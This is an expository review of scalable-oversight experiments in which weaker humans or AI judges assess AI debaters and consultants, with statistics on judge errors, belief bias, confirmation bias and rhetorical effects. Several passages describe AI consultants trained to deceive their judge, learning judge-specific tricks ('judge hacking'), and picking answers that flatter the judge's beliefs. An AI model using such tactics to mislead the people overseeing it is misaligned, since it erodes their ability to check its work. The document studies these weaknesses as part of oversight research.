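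In another class of cases, clearer in the second study, the correct answer was hard to defend, whatever the merits of the false one. It was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the misjudged debates, and the story only implied it in 14%. The rules of evidence contributed to this difficulty. An AI judge became more accurate when it saw quotations without any arguments, because quotations favoured the correct side, and less accurate when it saw arguments without quotations.

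Khan and colleagues also pooled several human verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones. With six verdicts per question, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The remaining errors were mostly ones that judges shared. The test had only 47 questions, so most judges can have accepted the false answer on only one or two.

The AI judge's errors were more systematic. Repeated votes by GPT-4-Turbo removed only 19% of its errors in debate and none in consultancy, so it mostly misjudged the same transcripts each time. Human accuracy also varied much more from question to question with dishonest consultants than with honest ones. This fits the idea that some false answers are easier to defend than others, but part of the difference arises because, with only a few verdicts per question, a success rate near 60% produces more scatter than one near 90%.

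### Persuasive consultants and a trusting judge

Khan and colleagues tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They had a model write up to 32 versions of an argument and keep the one that a stand-in for the judge rated most convincing. They scored debaters with Elo, the rating system from chess, giving each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. The same model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters, so more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate.

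In consultancy, by contrast, the extra persuasion helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, and the judge became less accurate. With highly optimised speakers, an AI judge was right 54% of the time in consultancy and 76% of the time in debate.

Part of this contrast came from the judge. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Michael, one of those colleagues, said in his talk that the judge "basically believed" the consultant.

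The agreement rate and the accuracy together give the judge's error rates for honest and dishonest consultants. Suppose that half of the consultants are honest and that the judge accepts a share *h* of the honest ones and a share *d* of the dishonest ones. The judge then agrees with the consultant in A = (*h* + *d*)/2 of sessions and is right in C = (*h* + 1 − *d*)/2, so *h* = A + C − ½ and *d* = A − C + ½. If A is 90% and C is 54%, the judge accepted about 94% of honest consultants and 86% of dishonest ones, a difference of only 8 percentage points.

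Arnesen and colleagues wanted a tougher judge, so they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from the two earlier experiments. They then trained one copy of a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates before this judge and another to win as a consultant. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although nobody had told the debaters which answers were correct. Consultancy training left the judge's accuracy at about 68%.

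They did not report errors by speaker, but we can calculate them with the formulas above. The consultant won 36% of its sessions before training on the judge's verdicts and 50% afterwards. Accuracy stayed at 68%, so false acceptances rose from about 18% to 32%, while false rejections fell from 46% to 32%. The judge had become much easier to deceive, which overall accuracy alone does not show.

The table sets these results beside the earlier ones. Figures with "about" come from calculation rather than from the papers.

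| Consultant | Judge | Accuracy | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | Human | 74% | about 12% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | Human | 80% | 26% | 13% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, optimised to persuade | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | about 6% | about 86% |
| Llama 3 8B, before training to persuade | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 68% | about 46% | about 18% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training to persuade | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 68% | about 32% | about 32% |

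The trained consultant had also learned habits that worked mainly on its own judge. It quoted less of the story, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from the first. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words as before. Debaters that did well before the original judge also did well before a different one, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This looks like a mild form of judge hacking, which having an opponent seems to have discouraged.

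Rebuttals improved accuracy surprisingly little. A judge who heard one consultant was right 68% of the time. Combining separate verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72%, and letting the judge read both sets of speeches together raised it to 75%. Debate, in which each speaker could also reply to the other, reached 77%. Most of the gain came from hearing both cases, and one-round debates without rebuttals were just as accurate as two-round ones. The protocols in the theoretical work depend on an honest debater who exposes the lie, so these experiments are a weak test of them.

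### Letting the consultant choose

Reading comprehension is a narrow test because the judge's only disadvantage is not seeing the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, where the judge sees everything but is often a weaker model. Judges did better with debate than with assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. But on tasks without hidden text, weaker judges did little or no better after reading a debate than when they answered the question alone.

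The researchers examined 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, all without hidden text. Half were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw. The other half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Six of those 12 questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had won by choosing a convenient reading, a defence that no quotation or calculation can refute.

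Kenton and colleagues warned that assigned consultancy was probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Fabien Roger had made this objection in detail in *Open consultancy*. In his alternative, the consultant chooses which side to defend and earns a reward for convincing the judge. After training, its choice is the final answer.

Suppose a judge would accept the correct side of a question 55% of the time and the incorrect side 50% of the time. With assigned consultants, the judge would be right 52.5% of the time. In open consultancy, where the system chooses its side, a system that knew these odds would pick the correct side every time. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY. But if the incorrect side had the 55% chance, the system would pick that side every time.

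One of the researchers behind the debate experiments replied that the even split was meant to measure how much a protocol adds. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by always agreeing with it, so it is hard to tell good supervision from bad. The researcher argued that open consultancy should instead be compared with open debate, where the system also chooses its answer. A second critic doubted that the truth is more convincing in consultancy, since a consultant can make a plausible case that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge who hears only one case may accept either. Roger agreed that assigned consultancy is useful for testing whether debate works, and that debate would probably do better with very capable systems.

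Assigning the answer makes a system defend false answers that it would never choose, which shows how well they can be defended. Researchers can see which false answers would actually come up by letting the system choose.

Kenton and colleagues tried the open versions by reusing the existing sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They found and corrected an error in this selection after questions from Roger. The consultant's choice was correct on 88% of the questions with hidden texts, 84% of the other written questions and 71% of those with images. Judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong.

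On the written questions without hidden texts, a judge who believed every consultant would be right 84% of the time but would catch none of the consultant's mistakes. In open debate, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but they also rejected more of the correct ones. Weaker judges were less accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy, although they were much better at noticing when the stronger model was mistaken.

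The consultant's own mistakes were also harder to reject than incorrect answers assigned without regard to what it believed. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder. If so, assigning incorrect answers at random mixes those questions with easier ones. But these consultants had not learned to choose whatever would convince the judge, so the experiment shows how judges handle honest mistakes, not what a system would do under pressure to win. The 2026 training study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues came closer to testing that.

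### When a few checks help the liar

In a small experiment with Meta's Llama models, judges did worse when they could check a few facts than when they could check none. The debaters held three debates on each of 106 questions about three fictional continents. They could read descriptions of the continents, but the judge could only ask another model whether a description supported a particular statement. One judge had 70 billion parameters, like the debaters, and the other had 8 billion.

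| Checks allowed | Dishonest debater's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

The figures for up to five checks come from 318 debates each, but the one for twenty checks comes from only 39. A dishonest debater with a true win rate of 7% would still lose all 39 debates about one time in 17. Twenty checks may well solve the problem, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

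The larger judge went wrong mostly because the checking model rejected statements that were true or nearly true. For example, the judge asked whether a text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". Errors like this could make an honest debater look like a liar. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as support for the whole argument. This mistake probably favours false answers that a debater can surround with accurate details. Besides the ability to check statements, judges would need a more accurate checker and a better way of choosing what to check.

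The 1.9% is the strangest figure in the table because, without checks, the judge knew nothing about these continents and the dishonest debater could have invented any facts. In the published example, the question was whether a blockade had strengthened one country's economy. The dishonest debater could have denied its opponent's main facts, which were that iron production had overtaken the old bronze production and that a rival had lost toll revenue. Instead, it accepted them and argued that they mattered less than they seemed.

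### Weak lies or weak liars

Companies train their models to be truthful, so a model assigned a false answer may defend it badly. Experimenters can then mistake the model's weakness for a weakness of the answer. The gap between human consultants and GPT-4 shows how large this effect could be, since both defended the same kind of false answer and GPT-4 was worse at deceiving people.

While designing their experiment, Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned a false answer often conceded, or admitted the errors they had put into their own solutions. This was common on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and rewriting the instructions did not stop it. One small change of wording caused concessions on another 3% of questions. This is partly why the team preferred QuALITY, where a long story usually contains some quotations that support the wrong answer. They note that if debaters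 always conceded when they were wrong, the judge would be 100% accurate and the protocol would be useless. In *Arguing for the Truth?*, Mester saw similar behaviour from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which sometimes challenged their assigned positions on grounds of ethics or scientific accuracy.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) trace the confound to how earlier experiments defined lying. Those experiments treated defending an incorrect answer as lying, but a liar must also believe that the answer is false. A debater who believes a wrong answer may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the right one.

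One study used questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, to separate belief from truth. It asked four models each of 300 questions five times, then reworded the question, and kept the 145 questions on which every model held to its view. The models then debated one another with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, in both debate and consultancy. But when another model directly compared arguments by the same debater, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs more highly, especially for clarity and relevance.

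Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' views. Language models learn from similar data, and if most of them favour the same side of a dilemma, a debater who argues for its own belief is usually also arguing for the judge's. This would explain why the better arguments lost more often. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers measured the debaters' beliefs but not the judge's.

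Before some of the sessions, models chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with their own. They tended to pick the judge's side, even though they had not been trained to win. This suggests that the side a system chooses in open consultancy may not reveal what it believes.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need true and false answers that the debater believes, and true and false answers that it does not. The usual experiments include few cases in which truth and belief differ. On Kenton and colleagues' questions with hidden texts, the model believed the correct answer 88% of the time, so it nearly always disbelieved the false answer too. The exceptions are the consultant's own mistakes, which judges found hard to reject. This could be because the questions were difficult, as the researchers suggest, or because the consultant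 argues better when it is sincere.

Some evidence for debate does not depend on models that lie badly. The 84% accuracy in human debate came from people who had practised arguing for whichever side they were given. But the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech, so lying about these stories may have been harder. Michael and colleagues hid the timing from judges so that it would not reveal the answer. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters also learned to win with both correct and incorrect answers, and the judge still became more accurate, though only by 4 points and with a small model.

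The confound matters most for comparisons between answer classes. A model may refuse to defend a false medical claim but readily argue for a misreading of a character's motives in a story. The medical claim would then look hard to defend, even though a model without that reluctance might defend it easily. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both suggest experiments with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless, but none of these teams tested one.

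## Experiments that vary the judge's beliefs and the debaters' rhetoric

Judges often already have an opinion about the question, and it changes how they evaluate an argument. In one such effect, which psychologists call belief bias, people tend to accept weak arguments for conclusions they find believable and reject sound arguments for ones they don't.

In the classic experiments, Evans, Barston and Pollard (*On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, 1983) gave people short arguments and asked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises. One argument was roughly "No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. Another was roughly "No nutritious things are cheap; some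 vitamin tablets are cheap; therefore some vitamin tablets are not nutritious." This conclusion does follow, though many people would doubt it.

People accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable but only 18 points when it was believable. They may have hardly checked the logic when they believed the conclusion. Deans-Browne and Singmann reported in *Cognition* in 2026 that, for everyday arguments too, prior beliefs influence how good an argument seems more than its actual quality does.

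In a debate, belief bias helps only the debater defending the answer that the judge already believes, whereas either debater can adopt a confident style. Both kinds of effect appear in recent oversight experiments, and they matter differently for finding weak answer classes.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, sought judges with strong opinions. From 650 candidates, they recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. The debaters and consultants were all GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had sources to cite.

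| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The advantage of 4.7 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, so the table is not evidence that debate works better for people with mainstream views. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy. The session counts imply that mainstream judges believed 71% of the incorrect consultants and sceptical judges only 53%, while the two groups believed correct consultants about equally often (86% and 82%). Perhaps people who trust scientific authority also trusted an AI system that cited journals, and the sceptics' general distrust happened to protect them.

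The consultancy sessions also differ in whether the consultant argued for or against the judge's first answer. The difference between the two groups looks like a milder version of what the 1983 experiments found.

| Arguments accepted | Conclusion fits the person's belief | Conclusion conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syllogisms | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid syllogisms | 71% | 10% |
| Correct consultants | 90% | 75% |
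| Incorrect consultants | 81% | 51% |

An incorrect consultant who confirmed the judge's first answer did slightly better than a correct one who contradicted it (81% against 75%). Each of those conditions had fewer than a hundred sessions, so the 6-point gap may be chance. The 30-point gap between incorrect consultants who confirmed the judge's first answer and those who contradicted it is too large to be chance. Some of that gap may come from the claims themselves, because a claim that many people get wrong at first may have a false answer that is more plausible to any judge. Either way, the judge's error rate depends heavily on which false answer the consultant defends.

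Debate reduced this dependence, but much of it remained. Rahman and colleagues report how often judges switched from a right first answer to a wrong one, and the reverse, at three levels of initial confidence. These rates give the dishonest debater's win rate in each case.

| Judge's confidence in the first answer | Dishonest debater's wins when the judge began right | Dishonest debater's wins when the judge began wrong |
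|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 12% | 38% |
| 40–70% | 20% | 50% |
| Above 70% | 13% | 67% |

A judge who was right 70% of the time overall still sided with the dishonest debater in two-thirds of the debates that began with a confident mistake. Debate mainly helped by stopping judges from abandoning right answers. Among judges who began confident and right, 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy. Among those who began confident and wrong, debate corrected 33% and consultancy 42%. That difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that having an opponent helped. This is consistent with Michael and colleagues' analysis of misjudged sessions, where an opponent seemed to help more against hidden evidence than against false intuitions.

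### Weaker beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose technical subjects on which most people have only a vague opinion, such as supersonic aircraft, images of black holes and the 3D printing of organs. For each subject they wrote a true and a false general belief, then pairs of specific statements that followed from them. For instance, someone who thinks no reliable supersonic aircraft has ever existed will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and find it more plausible that the government funded some research and gave up. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three short turns each.

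The project involved 507 people in five experiments, but its main result comes from the 92 who read a debate and judged it alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it, and their gains were 11 and 4 points. Across all 324 readers, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. The final gap between the debate and consultancy groups, about 9 points, could also be due to chance in groups of this size. The better evidence for debate is that far more people corrected a mistake than made a new one.

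Accuracy rose more among people who held the false general belief (from 20% to 44%) than among those who held the true one (from 62% to 70%), though the first group also had more room to improve. After the debate, 56% of the first group still chose the false statement, compared with 30% of the second. Neither group's change is statistically reliable alone, but the direction agrees with Rahman and colleagues' finding that debate can move people away from a false belief, although a false answer that fits the belief remains much easier to defend.

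In a further experiment, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which was not reliably better than guessing, though it was close to that of the people who judged the statement they had read about. Similar accuracy in the two groups would suggest that debate had changed people's general view of the subject and not just their answer, but this result is too uncertain to show that.

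### AI judges with instructed beliefs

As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker Anthropic model, chose the right statement about 85% of the time before reading any arguments. To create mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues added a general belief to the model's instructions, giving half of the judges a true belief and the other half a false one.

| Protocol | Accuracy with a true belief | Accuracy with a false belief |
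|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Debate, then a related question | 88.9% → 96.5% | 14.6% → 5.6% |
| Consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% |

Debate pushed each judge further towards the belief it started with. Averaged over both kinds of judge, accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% before debate to 50.8% after. The changes in the first row are small enough to be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in the second row and in all seven of the study's experiments with panels of AI judges.

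Consultancy did the reverse, but not really by correcting the judge's beliefs. A judge that tends to believe any consultant will drift towards 50% accuracy when half of the consultants are honest, which raises accuracy for a judge that starts at 11% and lowers it for one that starts at 92%. In debate, the judge hears a case for each side and can pick the one that fits its existing beliefs, as belief bias would predict.

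A judge might keep a false belief simply because it is obeying the instruction to answer from its assigned viewpoint, even though the instructions also told it to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Other models also behaved differently. After debate, GPT-5.2 judges with false beliefs fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro judges rose from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o judges from 17.7% to 26.8%. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated the human judges' backgrounds and opinions reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, higher than the human judges' own accuracy. The model and the wording of the instructions evidently affect how much an assigned belief overrides the model's own knowledge.

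The Claude judges with false beliefs reported less confidence when they were right than when they were wrong, so keeping only their confident verdicts would lower their accuracy. But human judges' accuracy rose from 61% to 74% when Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

### Panels

Carro and colleagues also put AI judges into panels of three or seven. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and mixed panels combined several companies' models with varied personal backgrounds. A slight majority of each panel held one belief and the rest held the other. The judges read the debate, answered, discussed it for three rounds and answered again.

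Some judges in the minority gave up the right answer to join a mistaken majority, and others gave up the wrong answer to join a correct one.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

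Carro and colleagues offer two interpretations of the results from the uniform panels. The false answers may have been more persuasive, which would count against the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Alternatively, judges with false beliefs may have held them more firmly than judges with true beliefs held theirs, even though the instructions took the same form in both cases.

The mixed panels favour the second reading. They discussed the same statements and read the same debates, so if the false answers were more persuasive in themselves, those answers should have kept their advantage when the judges changed. However, minority judges with true beliefs reported slightly more confidence than those with false beliefs (81.5 against 78.7) and still gave way more often. This counts against the second reading if confidence measures commitment, but a model instructed to keep a viewpoint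 may do so without reporting any extra confidence.

There may be little to explain. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference in uniform panels could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55), and the reversal is statistically clear only with seven judges. Mixed panels also differed from uniform ones in both models and personas, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

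The evidence that the majority sways judges is stronger. In uniform panels of three, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges and 5.1% of majority judges changed theirs. Requiring agreement also cut the share of panels with the right answer from 49% to 44%, but the 4.1% of panels that never agreed were counted as wrong, which may explain much of the drop.

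Discussion made people more confident but no more accurate (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Voting looked better when Carro and colleagues sorted human judges of the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact. The majority verdict was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. But where most of the group held the false general belief, the majority was still wrong in 58% of cases, as jury theory predicts when voters share a mistake.

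### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

A judge with no opinion may adopt the AI system's. A judge who knows that a model is usually right has a reason to believe its answer before checking anything, and may then show confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already thinks.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. They gave new probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave final ones. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

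People became more confident in the model's answer when they read it, and more confident still after their research, even on the 12 questions that the model had got wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions than on the others, so the research had some value. The researchers offered the second wave of participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not remove the effect.

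Many participants had treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), quotes one who had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and wrongly concluded that the AI must be correct. Like a debater's silence, a search that finds no flaw is good evidence for an answer only if it would probably have found any flaw that existed, and these searches often wouldn't have. Half of the participants worked from a list of research questions that GPT-4 had suggested. For the answers that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. Participants with the list did no better than those without it, with 73% accuracy compared to 74%.

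A judge can reasonably become more confident in a single wrong answer when a search finds nothing against it, but an average rise in confidence across wrong answers suggests a mistake in reasoning. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and research turns up a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. A careful judge should raise their confidence from 75% to 83% after finding no contradiction and lower it to 27% after finding one. Their average confidence across all the wrong answers would then fall to about 60%. An average rise means that people gave too much weight to supporting details or too little to warning signs, unless the online sources for these 12 questions were themselves misleading. That is possible, since whatever misled the model could also mislead a reader.

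Ten other people answered the questions using only online research and also averaged 73%. The group is tiny and its members' scores ranged from 50% to 90%, but the result suggests that seeing a mostly correct answer may not make a judge more accurate. Even if accuracy stays the same, seeing the answer may change which mistakes the judge makes, by leading the judge to repeat the model's.

Hearing a case for the other answer helped somewhat. In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each discuss four such questions with GPT-3.5, an older model. On the questions where the model's first answer was wrong, people ended up wrong in 120 of 192 cases, or about 62%. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer, and were more accurate than the others when it was wrong. The researchers had not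 planned that comparison, and overall accuracy did not clearly improve. These participants' probability estimates were also less accurate, because the model was right three times in four and trusting it was a reasonable policy on average.

This kind of trust, like that of the trusting judge in the introduction, favours any answer the AI system proposes. Belief bias depends on the content of the answer, so it makes the judge more likely to accept some false answers and less likely to accept others. A system that proposes an answer the judge finds believable would benefit from both effects.

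### Rhetoric that works for either side

Style can move a judge whichever answer it supports. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four rhetorical styles on 369 people, using debates about detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges read only the debate and had to say who was guilty. In the styled versions, one of the two debaters did one of the following:

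- anchoring, which meant tying later arguments back to the facts it had presented at the start;
- committing a fallacy, such as treating whatever happened first as the cause of what came next;
- using legal or technical jargon;
- arguing at greater length than necessary.

Liu and colleagues gave each style to the culprit's accuser in some versions and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others. Overall, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically reliable on its own. The longer versions also included an additional supporting reason, so judges may have been responding partly to substance rather than length.

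The styles seem to have helped true and false accusations about equally. The study's totals imply that judges sided with the styled debater about 60% of the time when it accused the culprit and about 57% of the time when it accused the innocent suspect. Overall accuracy was therefore roughly 51% with or without the styles. That is barely better than guessing, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspects whom earlier readers of the stories found most suspicious.

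The 8.6-point figure is too high as an estimate for ordinary rhetoric in these styles, because the researchers filtered the debates before showing them to people. They gave each debate to six AI judges and kept it only if the style had changed at least one judge's verdict in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Otherwise, they generated a new version. This selection is more realistic for a debater trained to win, since training also keeps whatever changes the judge's verdict. It might even be too weak, because training could select for thousands of rounds against the actual judge.

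Oddly, the styles helped only the second speaker, compared with the unstyled debates. In those debates, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker. That share was 67% when the first speaker used a style and 50% when the second speaker did. The estimate of 8.6 points is half the gap between the last two figures. The first speaker's lack of benefit may be due to chance, since only 72 people judged unstyled debates, or the first speaker may have had little left to gain.

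Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order within each never changed. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and second in those about a briefcase and a trophy. The gap could also arise if the innocent suspects in the second pair simply looked guiltier. Adding judges wouldn't rule this out, because the comparison would still be between two stories and two others. On the unstyled debates, the six AI judges did better on the second pair (8 correct verdicts out of 12, against 5 out of 12 on the first).

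Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing AI judges each debate in both orders. How much the order mattered depended on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42% of the time when it came second. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 68% to 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference.

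Recognising a style did not make judges more accurate. Only 30% of the judges who read a styled debate could say which side had used the style. They sided with that debater less often than other judges did (48% versus 63%) but were right about equally often (52% versus 51%). Since the honest debater used the styles as often as the dishonest one, discounting them hurt accuracy as much as it helped. Judges who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Physical evidence may be a better guide, or the stories that were easier to solve may have contained more of it.

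These effects need different treatment from belief bias. Researchers can cancel the effect of speaking order by running each debate in both orders and averaging the verdicts. A debater can answer jargon with jargon, so a style that works for both sides need not favour any class of answer once both have learned it. It could still make verdicts less informative. Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used a style. In consultancy, there is no opponent to match the style.

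Neither remedy changes what the judge already believed. Swapping the speakers does not make a believable falsehood any less believable, and an honest debater cannot adopt it without giving up the truth. A system that chooses its own answer can also look for such falsehoods, much as the models that debated moral dilemmas tended to pick the judge's side.

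## Experiments on accepting and rejecting a proposed solution

When a company trains a model on open-ended tasks, the model writes its own solution instead of defending an assigned answer, and a judge decides whether to reward it. Several experiments in 2026 copied this arrangement, with a proposer, a judge and often a critic. Researchers can then count false acceptances and false rejections separately, even when the judge hears both sides, which they can't do in a debate between two fixed answers.

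### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A lenient judge accepts all 100. A careful judge accepts 60 of the 80 correct solutions and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Lenient judge | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances (CA) | 80 | 60 |
| False acceptances (FA) | 20 | 4 |
| Correct rejections (CR) | 0 | 16 |
| False rejections (FR) | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
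| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0 | 0.46 |

The lenient judge has the higher accuracy but never catches a mistake. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging two scores, one for each verdict:

- F1 for accepting = 2CA / (2CA + FA + FR)
- F1 for rejecting = 2CR / (2CR + FA + FR)

The lenient judge gets 0.89 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, while the careful judge gets 0.83 and 0.57.

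The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four counts in one formula:

(CA × CR − FA × FR) / √[(CA + FA)(CA + FR)(CR + FA)(CR + FR)]

It is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. (For the lenient judge the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.)

Neither measure shows whether a judge errs by accepting wrong solutions or by rejecting correct ones. Suppose that half of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts all the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones has a Matthews coefficient of 0.65, and so does a judge who rejects all the wrong ones and 20 of the correct ones.

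### What a critic changes

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle solution if it matched the target grid exactly. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. In open consultancy it also read the proposer's arguments for the solution, and in debate it read both the proposer's and a critic's arguments. The critic could agree with the proposer, so no model had to argue for something it thought was false.

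The researchers tested five pairings, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge. They ran each pairing in four formats, some with the later speeches and some without. In 14 of these 20 combinations, false acceptances made up at least 70% of the judge's errors, even though only about 26% to 40% of the solutions were wrong.

In three of the five pairings, debate reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and false rejections changed by less than 3 points. Those figures are shares of all solutions, right and wrong, so the effect on wrong solutions alone is much larger. The table below converts them to approximate rates, using the published share of wrong solutions in each pairing.

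| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Wrong solutions accepted, consultancy → debate | Correct solutions rejected, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% |
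| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% |

Macro-F1 rose by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and hardly changed in the other two. But even with a critic, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions.

Some of the errors the critic corrected were caused by the proposer's explanation. When the Claude judge saw only the solution, 21.0% of its verdicts were false rejections and 16.0% were false acceptances. The proposer's explanation helped it recognise correct solutions, which cut false rejections to 2.5%, but also made wrong solutions more convincing, which raised false acceptances to 27.7%. Adding the critic lowered false acceptances to 18.5%, still slightly above the rate with no arguments. This judge therefore did better with the full debate than alone because it rejected fewer correct solutions.

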